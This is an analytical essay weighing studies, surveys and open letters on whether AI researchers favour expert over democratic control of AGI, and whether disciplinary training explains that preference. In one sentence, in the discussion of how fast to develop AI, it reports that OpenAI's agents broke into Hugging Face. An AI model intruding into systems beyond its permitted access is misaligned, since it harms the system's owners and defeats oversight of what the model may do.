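In the debate over whether rules can keep AGI safe, Graham uses much the same point from Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist, to represent both technical and philosophical writing. He quotes Yampolskiy's 2015 book for the technical side, on the danger that rules will contain undetectable loopholes, and a 2013 article by Yampolskiy for the philosophical side, on the danger that a machine will discover all the loopholes.

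The remark about human nature comes from a 2012 article by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, which Graham quotes as an example of technical writing. He also quotes other works by each of them as philosophical writing. All three then worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which was part of the university's philosophy faculty. Singer, who argues most strongly for rule by scientists, taught ethics at a business school.

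If the sorting errors were random, they would make any real difference between engineers and philosophers look smaller than it is. But they may not be random, because a philosopher whose article ends up in an engineering database has probably written about engineering problems, and may take a more technical view of governance than other philosophers. The study can therefore show what each field's researchers would have found in their usual database, but it is much weaker evidence of what those researchers believed.

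The technical writers were also an unusual sample of engineers. Five of the ten technical works quoted on governance either have Ben Goertzel as an author or come from the AGI conference series that he helped start. In the 2010s, only a small minority of AI researchers were trying to build general intelligence directly.

Graham did the coding himself, and his description of the method mentions no second coder, who could have shown how often someone else would read the same paragraph as an argument for technocracy. He had tagged the works by database before coding them, so he knew whether each passage came from the technical or philosophical side, and he already expected the technical side to be more technocratic. That expectation could have affected how he read ambiguous paragraphs, even if he was careful.

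He also reported that another of his predictions failed, so he did not simply find whatever he was looking for. He had expected technical writers to judge actions by their consequences and philosophers to prefer moral rules, but the technical writers favoured moral rules more than the philosophers did.

The age of the texts is a more serious limitation. Graham collected them three years before ChatGPT, when most people considered AGI a remote possibility. At that time, a writer who wanted to put scientists in charge could imagine a panel of independent academics. By 2026 many of the people with the most relevant knowledge worked for a few frontier developers, and a computer scientist might well trust them less than independent academics. Graham also left out blogs, podcasts and company documents, where much of the argument about AGI takes place, though he thought academic training would have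 influenced many of the people who produce them.

### A gap between 21% and 7%

To support the contrast, Graham cites a survey that Müller and Bostrom carried out in 2012 and 2013 and reported in *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016). As he reports it, 21% of "theoretical" respondents felt that AGI was likely to have extremely bad results, compared with 7% of "technical" ones. He uses the theoretical respondents to approximate the philosophy side, and argues that people who doubt AGI will be good have less reason to care how well its builders could regulate it.

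Müller and Bostrom invited about 550 people from four groups and received 170 replies. They asked about "high-level machine intelligence", meaning AI that can carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Respondents had to assume it would exist one day and divide 100% probability among five possible long-term effects on humanity, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad", which meant an existential catastrophe.

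| Group | Replies | Average probability of "extremely bad" | Average probability of "bad" or "extremely bad" |
|---|---|---|---|
| People at a conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 43 of 88 | 18% | 35% |
| People at two conferences on AGI | 72 of 111 | 24% | 36% |
| Members of the Greek AI association | 26 of about 250 | 6% | 19% |
| The 100 most cited AI authors | 29 of 100 | 8% | 21% |

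Graham's figures match simple averages of these results, since 21 is halfway between 18 and 24, and 7 is halfway between 6 and 8. They are average probabilities, not the share of respondents who thought disaster likely. If everyone in a group gave disaster a 21% chance, the average would be 21%, but nobody in the group would have thought disaster likely.

The most worried of the four groups, the one from the AGI conferences, consisted mostly of technical people. Müller and Bostrom used the labels "theoretical" and "technical" and counted both kinds of conference as theoretical, but they also say that the vast majority of the people at the AGI conferences did technical work. Graham also treats papers from that conference series as technical when he quotes them.

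Moving the AGI group to the technical side, as Graham's own practice suggests, makes the gap much smaller than the one between 21% and 7%. The three technical groups then give "extremely bad" an average probability of about 17% if each group is weighted by its number of replies, or about 13% without weighting, compared with 18% for the philosophy conference.

Differences in who replied may also explain part of the original gap. The two theoretical groups came from conferences that Müller and Bostrom had organised or hosted, and their response rates were 49% and 65%, compared with 10% for the Greek association. Some respondents in the theoretical groups had attended a meeting about the risks of AGI, and people who attend such meetings are likely to take the risks seriously whatever they studied.

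Even a large and reliable gap would not show what kind of governance people want. Someone who expects a catastrophe might want the public to ban AGI, or might want a small group of specialists to control it before voters make a fatal mistake. The survey included no questions about either option.

### What machine-learning papers mean by "democratization"

A larger study of technical writing, *Understanding “Democratization” in NLP and ML Research* (Subramonian, Gautam and colleagues, 2024), examines the language of democracy. The researchers searched for words containing "democra" in all papers published before 24 November 2023 at three leading machine-learning conferences and in the main archive of research on natural language processing (NLP), the branch of AI that deals with human language. After removing irrelevant uses, such as the names of organisations, they had 916 excerpts from 506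 papers.

Two of the researchers labelled the first 300 excerpts separately, settled their differences and then labelled the rest separately. They sorted the papers by theme:

- 213 papers talked about democratising something.
- 67 mentioned things that democracy needs or benefits from, such as debate.
- 58 mentioned dangers to democracy, such as misinformation.
- 35 used democracy as a mathematical idea, for example by giving each of several programs one vote.

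The labellers agreed closely on these themes. Their Cohen's kappa, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.973 for themes stated openly in a paper and 0.887 for themes they had to infer. It was only 0.349 for more specific concepts, such as "access" or "equality", though some disagreement is understandable with 110 concepts to choose from. Graham reports no comparable figure, so readers can't tell whether his governance theme was as clear as Subramonian's themes or as hard to label consistently as these concepts.

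In the papers, "democratization" mostly meant wider access, through tools that cost less, need less computing power or work for people without special training. One paper, for example, expressed the hope of democratising the cost of training models. Seger and colleagues distinguished these senses of the word from democratising governance. Of the 213 papers, 59% gave no cause for the democratisation and 75% gave no goal.

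The papers that mentioned democracy in other ways were closer to political theory, and associated it with deliberation, debate and diversity. But few of the 506 papers discussed it at any length. In a slightly larger set that included papers later filtered out, about three-quarters used a democracy-related word only once. Subramonian and colleagues also found that 181 papers cited nothing from outside computer science, mathematics and linguistics, and that another 88 cited only one such work. Some papers were exceptions, including one that presented a mathematical model of how many representatives a democracy should have, given how competent the public is.

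The study included no philosophers, so its results can't show a difference between disciplines. They may appear to support Graham, because researchers who call cheap software "democratization" don't seem to have thought much about public control, but some philosophers may use the word just as loosely. The papers also concern machine learning in general, and researchers describing a method for training a translation model have little reason to discuss who should govern AGI.

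The search would also have missed a computer scientist who argued for public control using words such as "participation" or "regulation". Subramonian and colleagues warn that a paper may not fully reflect its authors' views, partly because authors write what reviewers reward. A researcher could vote for strict public control of AI and still put "democratising" in an abstract because it sounds good. So the study is good evidence of how technical papers use a word, but it gives no reason to think their authors oppose democratic governance.

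### Has anyone repeated the comparison?

Nobody seems to have repeated Graham's study with newer texts. Later studies of writing about AGI and AI risk classify it in other ways. *The Stories We Govern By* (2025) compares camps in the debate over AI risk, using one founding text from each. The text for the camp most concerned with human extinction comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research group in California. A single text can show what an organisation recommends, but not what computer scientists or philosophers tend to think.

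In *Unsocial Intelligence*, Blili-Hamelin, Hancox-Li and Smart (2024) sort definitions of AGI and argue that some hide choices about values by presenting AGI as purely technical. They want more democratic and participatory ways of imagining future machines. If they are right, a writer may favour governance by experts partly because of how they define AGI. For example, anyone who defines AGI by its scores on a set of tests will find it natural to leave the subject to the people who design tests. But the paper doesn't count how often each discipline uses each kind of definition. One of the three worked at Google Research, so working in industry does not rule out democratic views.

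Other writers compare disciplines, but not on who should control AGI. *Atomist or holist?* divides people in data science into atomists, who think facts can and should be kept apart from values, and holists, who think they can't. Its examples of atomists come from engineering, physics, computer science and economics, and those of holists from the humanities and law. This split would fit Graham's result, because expert control is easier to defend if facts can be separated from values. But the article doesn't count how many people in each discipline hold each view, and it adds that such assumptions largely cut across disciplines.

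*Interdisciplinary Confusion and Resolution in the Context of Moral Machines* finds that engineers and philosophers who work on machine ethics have different aims and methods, which lead to conflicting views on whether a machine could be moral. *The Disciplinary Language Transfer Problem* (2026) argues that words borrowed from psychology bring hidden assumptions into AI governance, so people design rules for a kind of machine that doesn't exist, one with stable values. Its argument is conceptual, and it has no data on what members of any discipline prefer.

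A study from outside AI gives a reason for caution about Graham's grouping of philosophers with anthropologists. *Experts' moral views on gene drive technologies* reports interviews with specialists about gene drives, which spread a genetic change through a wild population, for instance to wipe out mosquitoes that carry malaria. Philosophers and ethicists, like natural scientists and policymakers, were somewhat more inclined to favour using the technology, while social scientists and people from campaigning organisations were more cautious. The interviews concerned whether to use gene drives, and a view on that doesn't settle who should decide. But if philosophers and social scientists are similarly split on AGI, combining philosophy with anthropology could hide the difference.

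## What do surveys and open letters show about AI researchers' preferences?

Graham inferred researchers' preferences from paragraphs that many of them had written for other purposes. Asking them would be more direct. A decisive survey would describe a company whose tests suggest that its next system will be AGI, then ask computer scientists and philosophers who should have the final say on whether the company may train it. The options could range from the company's own researchers to a referendum.

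The survey would also need to ask whose decision should stand if the legislature and the experts disagreed. Somebody who chooses the agency may want one that the legislature can overrule, which is ordinary delegation, or one that nobody can overrule, which is technocracy. The organisers should avoid the word "democratic", since few people like to say they are against democracy. They would have to ask about other decisions too, such as how to share the profits, because a person can want experts to decide one thing and voters another.

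A survey would need about 385 replies from each discipline to have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of ten percentage points between them (50% against 60%, for example) at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a 20-point gap would take about 95 from each.

No published survey seems to have measured whether AI researchers prefer technocratic or democratic governance of AGI, and how that preference varies with their backgrounds. Researchers have answered related questions, such as whether they trust AI companies or expect governments to regulate too little. The results mostly compare researchers by employer or with the public.

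### Four thousand AI researchers

The largest survey of AI researchers' attitudes comes from University College London (UCL). For *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) collected 43,325 papers on AI from an online archive, identified 165,226 authors and emailed a random 99,516 of them. The survey ran from 20 June to 22 July 2024. The reported response rate of 7.6% counts everyone who started the questionnaire, but the analysis uses 4,260 replies, or about 4.3% of the people invited.

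With that many replies, chance alone would rarely move a percentage by more than about 1.5 points. Self-selection is a bigger problem, because people who answer questions about AI and society probably care about the subject more than most of their colleagues do. O'Donovan's team accepts that the sample is unlikely to be perfectly representative.

The respondents worked in at least 92 countries, and 77% of them were at universities or research organisations. Some were scientists from other fields who use AI in their work, and others were social scientists who study it. The paper compares respondents by employer, gender and some of their opinions, but not by discipline. It also uses earlier polls to compare them with the British public.

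Two-thirds of the researchers agreed that the creators of an AI system should be "held responsible" for its effects on the world. This surprised the UCL team, because it has been easy for developers of a technology to shift the blame onto its users. But the statement doesn't mention the kind of forum Bovens requires for accountability. A researcher could agree with it while thinking of a court, a parliament, a professional association or their own conscience.

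A majority also agreed that "the technology industry plays too big a role in setting priorities for AI research". This is the survey's clearest evidence against leaving decisions to companies, but it doesn't show who respondents think should set the priorities instead. Most respondents were academics, and academia has been losing ground to corporate laboratories. Some may want elected governments to set the direction of research, while others may want to set it themselves with public money.

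Most respondents wanted advanced AI models to be open source. Seger and colleagues would count this as democratising the use and development of AI, which can happen without the public having a say in its governance. The UCL team didn't define "open source", so respondents may have interpreted the term in different ways.

Only about a quarter of respondents thought companies should be free to train models on any publicly available text or images. Over 65% wanted some restriction, such as a right to opt out. The share who said companies should need the original creator's explicit permission was 47% among academics and 43% among industry researchers, a difference that was not statistically significant. So researchers in both sectors are willing to limit what AI companies may do, at least to protect other people's work. Almost all respondents also agreed that regulators should consider how AI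 affects different groups of people, which assumes that AI will be regulated.

### Who understands the risks?

The survey also asked researchers whether they agreed with statements about the public's competence. Researchers in companies were more likely than others to agree that "members of the public worry too much about the risks of AI". But similar proportions in each sector agreed that most people do not understand the potential risks, and that computer scientists are best placed to understand them. The sample was large enough that a big difference between sectors would probably have shown up.

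That result concerns knowledge rather than authority, though a technocrat would welcome it. You can think that a surveyor knows best whether a house will fall down and still think that the family should decide whether to buy it. The statement also doesn't separate technical risks, such as a model that ignores instructions, from social ones, such as unemployment, which economists presumably know more about than computer scientists do.

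Researchers were less united about how fast to develop AI. Tech Brew's *AI researchers are split on how AI will impact society* (2025) reports that about 40% disagreed that AI should be developed as quickly as possible, while 29% agreed. Respondents who thought AGI was inevitable were more likely to favour speed. In the whole sample, 51% thought it was inevitable, though the question neither defined AGI nor set a date. Anyone who is sure that AGI will arrive whatever people decide has little reason to support a vote on whether to build it, but might still want voters to decide who benefits.

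The researchers also gave these answers before the first "reasoning" models, which work through a problem step by step before answering, and two years before OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Some may have since changed their minds about speed or about companies.

### Four people in 3,718

The UCL team also asked an open question: "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They received 3,718 answers. One researcher sorted a tenth of them into draft categories, the team revised the categories together, and each answer then received up to three labels. Karanam explains in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that she did most of this by hand after automated methods had worked poorly, and that the categories involved subjective judgment.

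Some of the categories bear on governance. The numbers of people in the table are estimates from the published percentages.

| Main worry | Share of answers | People |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of AI | 10.6% | about 394 |
| Non-experts misunderstanding AI | 5.4% | about 201 |
| Too little, too much or badly designed regulation | 4.0% | about 149 |
| A few actors controlling AI | 3.9% | about 145 |
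| Existential risk | 3.4% | about 126 |
| Development for profit rather than the public interest | 3.2% | about 119 |
| The power and behaviour of big technology companies | 2.1% | about 78 |
| Lack of public involvement in governing AI | 0.1% | about 4 |

About 50 times as many researchers worried most about the public's understanding of AI as worried most about the public's exclusion from decisions. This fits the idea that AI researchers lean towards expert control.

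But the question asked for one worry, and people tend to name the harm they fear rather than the missing institution that might prevent it. A researcher who wants citizens' panels because a few companies have too much power would probably have written about the companies. Up to 9% of answers raised worries about concentrated power, profit or big technology companies, or somewhat less if some answers carried more than one of those labels. Many of these respondents might support public control if asked, while others might prefer an expert regulator.

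The answers on regulation are even harder to interpret because the category includes both people who fear too little regulation and people who fear too much.

The small share naming existential risk also matters for the competence argument, which is strongest when the danger is extreme. Most of these researchers worried more about issues such as misuse, misinformation and jobs, where people's interests differ and technical knowledge is less able to settle disagreements. They may still take extinction seriously. A further 4.0% worried most about keeping AI under human control or in line with human values. Karanam found that the share naming existential risk was similar in universities and companies.

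### Where researchers want the public involved

The fuller report on the same survey, the UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Visions, values, voices* (2025), concludes that researchers want the public involved "downstream, not upstream".

The terms "upstream" and "downstream" come from the study of science policy. Upstream decisions come early, when people choose what to research and what to build. Downstream decisions concern a technology that already exists or soon will. A parents' meeting about whether a school should use a chatbot is downstream, while a meeting about whether a company should train the next model, or whether the state should fund research on it, is upstream. Lazar and Pascal most want the public to decide whether to build AGI at all, which is about as far upstream as a decision can be.

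This finding is the best survey evidence that AI researchers favour expert control over the direction of AI. It also suggests that they might reconcile this preference with a belief in democracy by leaving the science to scientists and its uses to society. O'Donovan's team sees some evidence of such a "division of moral labour". The division looks reasonable for a technology that society can still refuse once it exists, but less so for AGI if, as some of its developers say, building it may be the dangerous step.

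The researchers also think industry has too much influence on research priorities, which are set early in the development of AI, but they don't seem eager to give that influence to the public. These answers are in some tension, but they would make sense together if many of the researchers thought that scientists, or public bodies advised by scientists, should have that influence.

The report also finds that researchers tend to hold a "deficit model" of the public, meaning that they attribute public worry about a technology mainly to ignorance of it. Roshni Modhvadia, a researcher at the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, described this finding in Communications of the ACM's *What Do You Think About AI?*. She contrasted it with her institute's polling, which suggests that people can have nuanced views of AI without knowing the technical details.

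Someone who holds the deficit model, which attributes public worry about AI to ignorance, has an obvious reason to involve the public late. They would want to explain AI to people first and would see no point in asking for their views before then. But a researcher can hold this model without favoring technocracy. One who thinks the public is badly informed might conclude that governments should pay for citizens' panels, where people get the time and help to learn.

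Researchers want AI to reflect human values but give little attention to social science. They think it is more important for society to debate the risks of AI than its benefits, so they do want some public debate. They also disagree with the public about who should be responsible for the safe use of AI. This is close to a disagreement about who should govern AI, but "responsible" could mean writing the rules, following them or paying for the damage.

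None of this shows that computer scientists differ from philosophers. Philosophers might also prefer to consult the public late, especially about their own research, since few academics in any field would want a citizens' panel to choose their next project.

### American experts and the American public

The Pew Research Center, a polling organisation in Washington, put many of the same questions to 5,410 American adults from 12 to 18 August 2024 and to 1,013 AI experts living in the United States from 14 August to 31 October (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025, *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence*). The public sample came from a panel that Pew recruits at random and weights to match the population. To find experts, Pew contacted authors and presenters from 21 conferences. It did not weight their replies, because nobody knows the makeup of the whole population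 of AI experts, so the results describe only the experts who answered.

| | Public | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| More concerned that the government will regulate AI too little than too much | 58% | 56% |
| Not confident that the government will regulate AI effectively | 62% | 53% |
| Want more control over how AI is used in their own lives | 55% | 57% |
| Expect AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years | 17% | 56% |

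The experts were far more hopeful about AI than the public was, but almost exactly as likely to fear weak regulation. So people can expect good things from AI and still want the government to restrain it. This counts against Graham's use of optimism as a stand-in for views on governance.

However, both technocrats and democrats can want more regulation. An expert who fears weak regulation may want a strong agency of scientists, stricter laws from Congress, or both. Low confidence in the government is just as ambiguous. A technocrat might distrust politicians for knowing too little about AI, and a democrat might distrust them for listening too much to AI companies. The question about control over AI in one's own life is about personal choice, such as switching a feature off, and someone can want that without wanting a say in collective decisions.

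The largest governance-related gap Pew found between groups of experts was in their confidence in companies. Among experts at colleges and universities, 60% had little or no confidence that American companies would develop and use AI responsibly, compared with 39% of those at private companies. These groups are defined by employer, and people might expect employees to think better of their own industry.

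Some of the 21-point gap between employer groups might also come from what people studied, if the ethicists and social scientists in the sample mostly worked at universities and the engineers were more often in companies. Pew chose conferences on business, policy, social science and ethics as well as on technical research, and the published comparison doesn't separate the effects of discipline and employer. An analysis would also need to account for gender, since 63% of the male experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the country, compared with 36% of the women.

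Pew finished its expert survey just before the November 2024 US election, and the experts' views may have changed since. Public confidence has stayed low. In a newer Pew poll of the public alone, reported by The Next Web (2026), 67% had little or no confidence in the government's ability to regulate AI effectively.

### Deference to scientists

Bao, Calice and Brossard (2025) surveyed 2,352 AI scientists for an article in the *Journal of Risk Research*, and about 8% of the people they contacted responded. They found the scientists through a database of published articles and contacted only the corresponding author of each. Like Pew, they compared scientists with the public. O'Donovan and colleagues summarise the results and consider the survey more robust than most.

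Bao and colleagues sorted respondents by how much risk and how much benefit they saw in AI. They used latent profile analysis, a statistical method that groups people whose answers follow similar patterns.

| Profile | AI scientists | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Ambivalent (high risks and high benefits) | 40.9% | 21.2% |
| Ambiguous | 28.8% | 45.9% |
| Positive | 20.6% | 4.4% |
| Sceptical | 9.5% | 25.3% |
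| Indifferent | 0.2% | 3.1% |

The most common view among scientists was that AI brings both large risks and large benefits. People with that view have to consider how much danger to accept for how much gain, and Dahl thought expertise could not settle questions like that. These scientists might therefore see a reason to let the public weigh the risks and benefits, or they might think that such a delicate choice needs careful people like themselves.

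Bao and colleagues also examined whether people's profiles were associated with their political ideology, the news they followed and their deference to scientific authority. Deference comes closer to technocracy than anything Pew asked about. In earlier work on public attitudes to biotechnology, Brossard and Matthew Nisbet measured it with statements such as "scientists know best what is good for the public". Anybody who strongly agrees with that trusts scientists' judgement of the public good as well as their facts. Dahl objected to would-be guardians' claim to have such judgement.

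But the analysis uses deference to help explain how people see the risks and benefits of AI. It could show whether deferential people are more hopeful about AI and whether liberals and conservatives see different dangers, but not whether AI scientists are more deferential than philosophers, since there was no group of philosophers to compare them with. Giving the deference statements to both groups, with AGI as the subject, would be much more useful than collecting another set of forecasts.

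### Three smaller or older surveys

In 2019, a team that included researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, then at Oxford University, surveyed AI researchers about their trust in institutions. The 524 respondents, about 17% of the people invited, had published at two leading machine-learning conferences. They had a lot of trust in international and scientific organisations to shape AI in the public interest, a moderate amount in most Western technology companies, and little in militaries, Chinese technology companies or Facebook. A majority also wanted machine-learning institutions to review research for possible harms before publication.

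The institutions these researchers trusted most are far removed from voters, and review before publication would let experts govern themselves. This fits a technocratic leaning, or at least an internationalist one. But researchers can trust a body to behave well without wanting it to make the final decisions, just as many people trust doctors more than politicians and still want politicians to set the health budget. The respondents also had no particular reason to think about AGI in 2019, and few could have guessed how much power OpenAI would have a few years later.

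In 2023 the Centre for the Governance of AI sent a survey to 92 leading experts in AGI companies, universities and civil society, and 51 replied. They rated 50 statements about what companies building AGI should do, and on average they agreed with all 50. For example, 98% supported having outside auditors examine models. The sample is too small to test whether views differed by employer. Even if the respondents had split evenly across the three sectors, each group would have had 17 people, with a margin of error of about 24 percentage points either way. The statements were also about how companies should behave, so respondents could agree with all of them without saying who should have power over the companies.

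The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), the field's main scientific society, came closer to asking about control in a survey of 475 people, published in 2025 as part of a report on the future of AI research. O'Donovan and colleagues note that 77% preferred to design AI systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit, while 23% preferred to pursue AGI directly. According to the AAAI report, 82% thought AGI should be publicly owned if private companies developed it, and about 70% opposed halting AGI research until there was a way to control it fully.

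The 82% is high for a group often assumed to be technocratic, and it puts many AI researchers close to Zimmermann and to Lazar and Pascal, who want a public developer of AI. But public ownership can coexist with expert control. The American government owns the laboratories that design its nuclear weapons, and Dahl chose nuclear weapons as his example of decisions the public no longer controlled. Some respondents might also have wanted public ownership mainly so that everyone shares the profits. The AAAI survey had no comparison group of philosophers either.

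### A comparison of disciplines, on a different question

One recent survey, *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026), does compare disciplines. In it, 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics answered a questionnaire, and 17 gave interviews. The team recruited most of them through the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, but also advertised on social media, so there is no meaningful response rate. Respondents chose their own main research area: 32 were technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying technology and society together), 25 worked on governance and 10 were normative, the category closest to philosophy.

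The study is about research methods. Bo and colleagues asked how useful it is to study AI's effects on actual people, through interviews, experiments or fieldwork, rather than with automated tests or simulated users. Researchers in all four areas valued such work, but the technical researchers tended to value it less than the others did, and they collaborated less across disciplines. Several technical interviewees, however, criticised their own field's habits, including its tendency to reduce a complicated harm to a single score.

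This result gives Graham little support. A researcher who sees little value in studying people might also see little value in consulting them, but the two views don't have to go together. Advertisers study people intensively without giving them power over the company, and a political theorist can defend the public's right to decide without having interviewed anyone. Ten normative researchers are also too few to represent philosophers, because one person changing their mind would move the group's result by ten percentage points.

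No newer survey seems to have compared how researchers in different disciplines think about who should control AGI. The UCL team could nearly have done so, since its mailing list included researchers from many fields. A similar survey could add a question about respondents' training and invite an equal number of philosophers.

### What signatures can show

Open letters are weaker evidence than surveys because the signatories select themselves. A letter shows how many people signed, but not how many read it and refused, or never heard of it. A thousand names could represent 1% of a profession or half of it. Signing is also all or nothing, so people who agree with a letter's main demand may endorse details they would not have chosen. Still, a letter can state a position on control more explicitly than any of these surveys did, and show that the position has serious supporters in a profession.

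The best-known letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (March 2023), came from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with extreme risks. It asked laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Its signatories included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. The letter said that decisions about such systems "must not be delegated to unelected tech leaders". But it proposed that laboratories and independent experts use the pause to write shared safety rules, overseen by outside experts, and all these experts would also be unelected. The letter also called for new regulatory authorities, so its overall position resembles delegation more than direct public control.

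In October 2025 the same institute published a shorter *Statement on Superintelligence*, which defined superintelligence as AI that can significantly outperform all humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. This is a higher standard than most definitions of AGI. The signatories want its development banned until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in".

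Because both conditions must hold, scientists and the public could each in effect block development. This rules out both pure technocracy, in which scientific consensus would be enough to lift the ban, and pure majority rule, in which voters could lift it against scientific advice. The arrangement resembles Brennan's epistocratic council with a veto, except that the public also gets a veto.

The statement is vague about how either condition would work in practice. It doesn't specify who would certify that scientists agree, or how many dissenters would be too many. The "public buy-in" might come from a referendum, a vote in parliament or a run of favourable opinion polls. Nor does the statement specify which public has to agree, which matters a great deal because the risks of superintelligence cross borders. "Buy-in" is also weaker than "control", because it suggests that people accept a plan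 somebody else has made. A company could win it with a good advertising campaign, which would give superintelligence legitimacy only in Weber's descriptive sense.

Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the computer scientists who did most to create modern AI, signed the call for a ban on superintelligence. So eminent technical researchers can support making AI development depend on the public's agreement. But politicians, religious leaders and celebrities, including Prince Harry, also signed, so the number of signatures tells us little about researchers. In the AAAI survey, about 70% of respondents opposed halting AGI research until full control was possible. Someone could oppose that halt and still support a ban on superintelligence, but the result suggests that the researchers who signed may not be typical of their profession.

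In the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2024), 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind argued that, without effective government oversight, current and former employees are "among the few people who can hold [the companies] accountable to the public". They asked the companies to let staff raise concerns without fear of retaliation. In Bovens's terms, such protection would support the information stage of accountability by giving outsiders the facts, but it would not give the public power to judge or punish the companies.

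The July 2026 employees' letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, goes further in that direction by asking for government action. Its signatories evidently don't think their employers' own experts should settle everything. The letter is a counterexample to the idea that technical workers want to be left alone, though a list of willing signatories doesn't show how many of their colleagues agree.

Asking a government to act is very different from asking for democratic control. A government might respond with a law passed after months of public debate, an order from the president, or an agency staffed largely by people from AI companies. Elected politicians would bear some responsibility in each case, but the public's influence would vary greatly. Some signatories may believe the public should decide, while others may have already decided what should happen and need a government to enforce it. This difference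 would show only if voters wanted AI to advance faster than the signatories thought safe.

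## Why might training shape the preference?

Even if Graham is right that computer scientists lean further towards expert control of AGI than philosophers do, their degrees may have little to do with it, because at least four explanations would account for the difference.

- Habits of thought. Engineering students spend years on problems that have correct answers, while philosophy students work on questions that stay open. If this affects how they think about government, the two groups should start university with similar views and drift apart as they study.
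- Selection. People who already dislike politics may choose engineering, and people who enjoy arguing about justice may choose philosophy. The gap should then exist on the first day of the course and grow little afterwards.
- Group interest. People may favour whichever arrangement gives power to people like themselves. Computer scientists should then want computer scientists in charge but be much cooler about a committee of economists, and philosophers should like ethics boards.
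- Closeness to the technology. People who build a system, people who use it and people who only hear about it may have different amounts of confidence in it. Their views should then depend more on their jobs than on their degrees.

More than one of these may be true. Most of the evidence comes from outside AI.

### Engineers and economists in government

Theorists of technocracy had long described the typical technocrat as someone who considers the job apolitical, distrusts politicians and doubts that ordinary citizens should have much say. Technocrats supposedly also see social conflict as a misunderstanding, judge a policy only by whether it works, and care more about how much a country produces than about who gets it. The theorists mostly assumed that people with technical training would think this way. The political scientist Robert Putnam tested that assumption in *Elite Transformation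 in Advanced Industrial Societies* (1977).

In 1970 and 1971 Putnam interviewed about 100 senior civil servants in each of Britain, Germany and Italy. Two coders rated each interview separately, without knowing what the official had studied. Each pair of figures in the table lists officials trained in natural science or technology (including engineers and doctors) first and social scientists (mostly economists) second.

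| | Britain | Germany | Italy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had a negative attitude to politics | 38% / 0% | 23% / 0% | 50% / 24% |
| Agreed that technical considerations must outweigh political ones | 46% / 18% | 62% / 29% | 100% / 93% |
| Scored high on elitism | 54% / 9% | 62% / 21% | 71% / 81% |
| Hoped for more social justice in future | 17% / 67% | 17% / 40% | 0% / 23% |

The elitism score combined answers to six statements, including "few people know what is in their real interest in the long run". Someone who agrees with that statement has a reason to oppose deciding AGI policy by referendum.

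The officials' behaviour matched their answers, at least in Germany, where civil servants could openly take part in party politics. More than half of the German officials did so, but none of the natural scientists and engineers among them did.

The economists don't fit the theorists' account, because economics is a technical subject too. In Britain and Germany, the social scientists were more comfortable with politics than either the engineers or the officials who had studied law or the humanities. So expertise doesn't by itself make people technocratic. In Italy, however, the social scientists scored even higher on elitism than the engineers. Putnam suggests this is because many of them had actually studied business.

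Putnam's results also suggest that group interest isn't the whole explanation. These officials were all senior and would have gained if civil servants had taken power from politicians, yet the economists and engineers wanted different things.

The samples included only 24 British, 13 German and 8 Italian natural scientists and engineers. Just 11 of the British officials were social scientists, so one person changing their mind would move that group's figure by nine percentage points. Putnam replies that a pattern found in three countries means much more than the same pattern in one. His point is fair for three rows of the table, but the elitism scores don't follow the pattern in Italy.

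The study's findings apply only partly to AI researchers. Most of the officials had left university three or four decades earlier, when computer science hardly existed as a degree. They had also chosen to work for a government, which most AI researchers haven't. Hardly any can have been philosophers, since the German and Italian officials in the law and humanities group were nearly all lawyers and the British ones had mostly studied subjects such as history and classics. That group is still the closest to philosophy, and its members were less likely than the engineers to put technical considerations first (22% did in Britain, 41% in Germany and 67% in Italy). This fits the direction of Graham's claim, although lawyers are a poor substitute for philosophers.

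### Did they think so before they studied?

Putnam interviewed each official once, so he couldn't see whether their views had changed. He did look for signs that careers explained the differences between the groups, but concluded that this explanation was "not proved". The groups had similar amounts of contact with politicians, their members had mostly worked in government for more than 25 years, and they weren't concentrated in departments that would account for their views.

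Many of the German social scientists were active Social Democrats whom Willy Brandt's government had recently hired to help reform the state. They were on average nine years younger than their colleagues, and half had joined after 1967. In this case, the government had clearly selected people who already wanted reform. But the British social scientists had similar attitudes without the party ties, so this kind of selection can't explain the whole pattern.

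Putnam guessed that university changes people and that people also choose courses that suit them ("a bit of both"), though he noted that evidence from the wider population tended to emphasise self-selection. His own data weakly supported self-selection, because the social scientists came from more modest families than their colleagues, a difference that existed before they took any course. If training did matter, he thought the style of analysis probably mattered more than the content. Science students, for instance, may learn to separate facts from values more strictly than other students.

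A panel study could separate the two explanations, because researchers would ask the same people the same questions several times. For example, they could ask new students whether experts should have the final say over AGI, then ask them again three years later.

| | Start of degree | End of degree |
|---|---|---|
| If selection explains the gap | Computer science 50%, philosophy 35% | Computer science 50%, philosophy 35% |
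| If training explains the gap | Computer science 42%, philosophy 42% | Computer science 50%, philosophy 35% |

A single survey at the end of the degree would give the same results in both cases. Surveys of working researchers, such as the UCL one, have this weakness too.

The panel would also have to track students who left or changed subject. If computer science students who loved politics switched to philosophy in their second year, the gap between the departments would grow even though nobody had changed their mind. Nobody seems to have run such a panel on the governance of AGI, so how much of any gap is due to training remains unknown.

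### Mistaking disagreement for ignorance

Technical training could lead researchers to favor technocracy by encouraging the deficit model, the idea that public worry comes from ignorance. People who hold this view think the worry should be corrected, while a democrat would take it into account.

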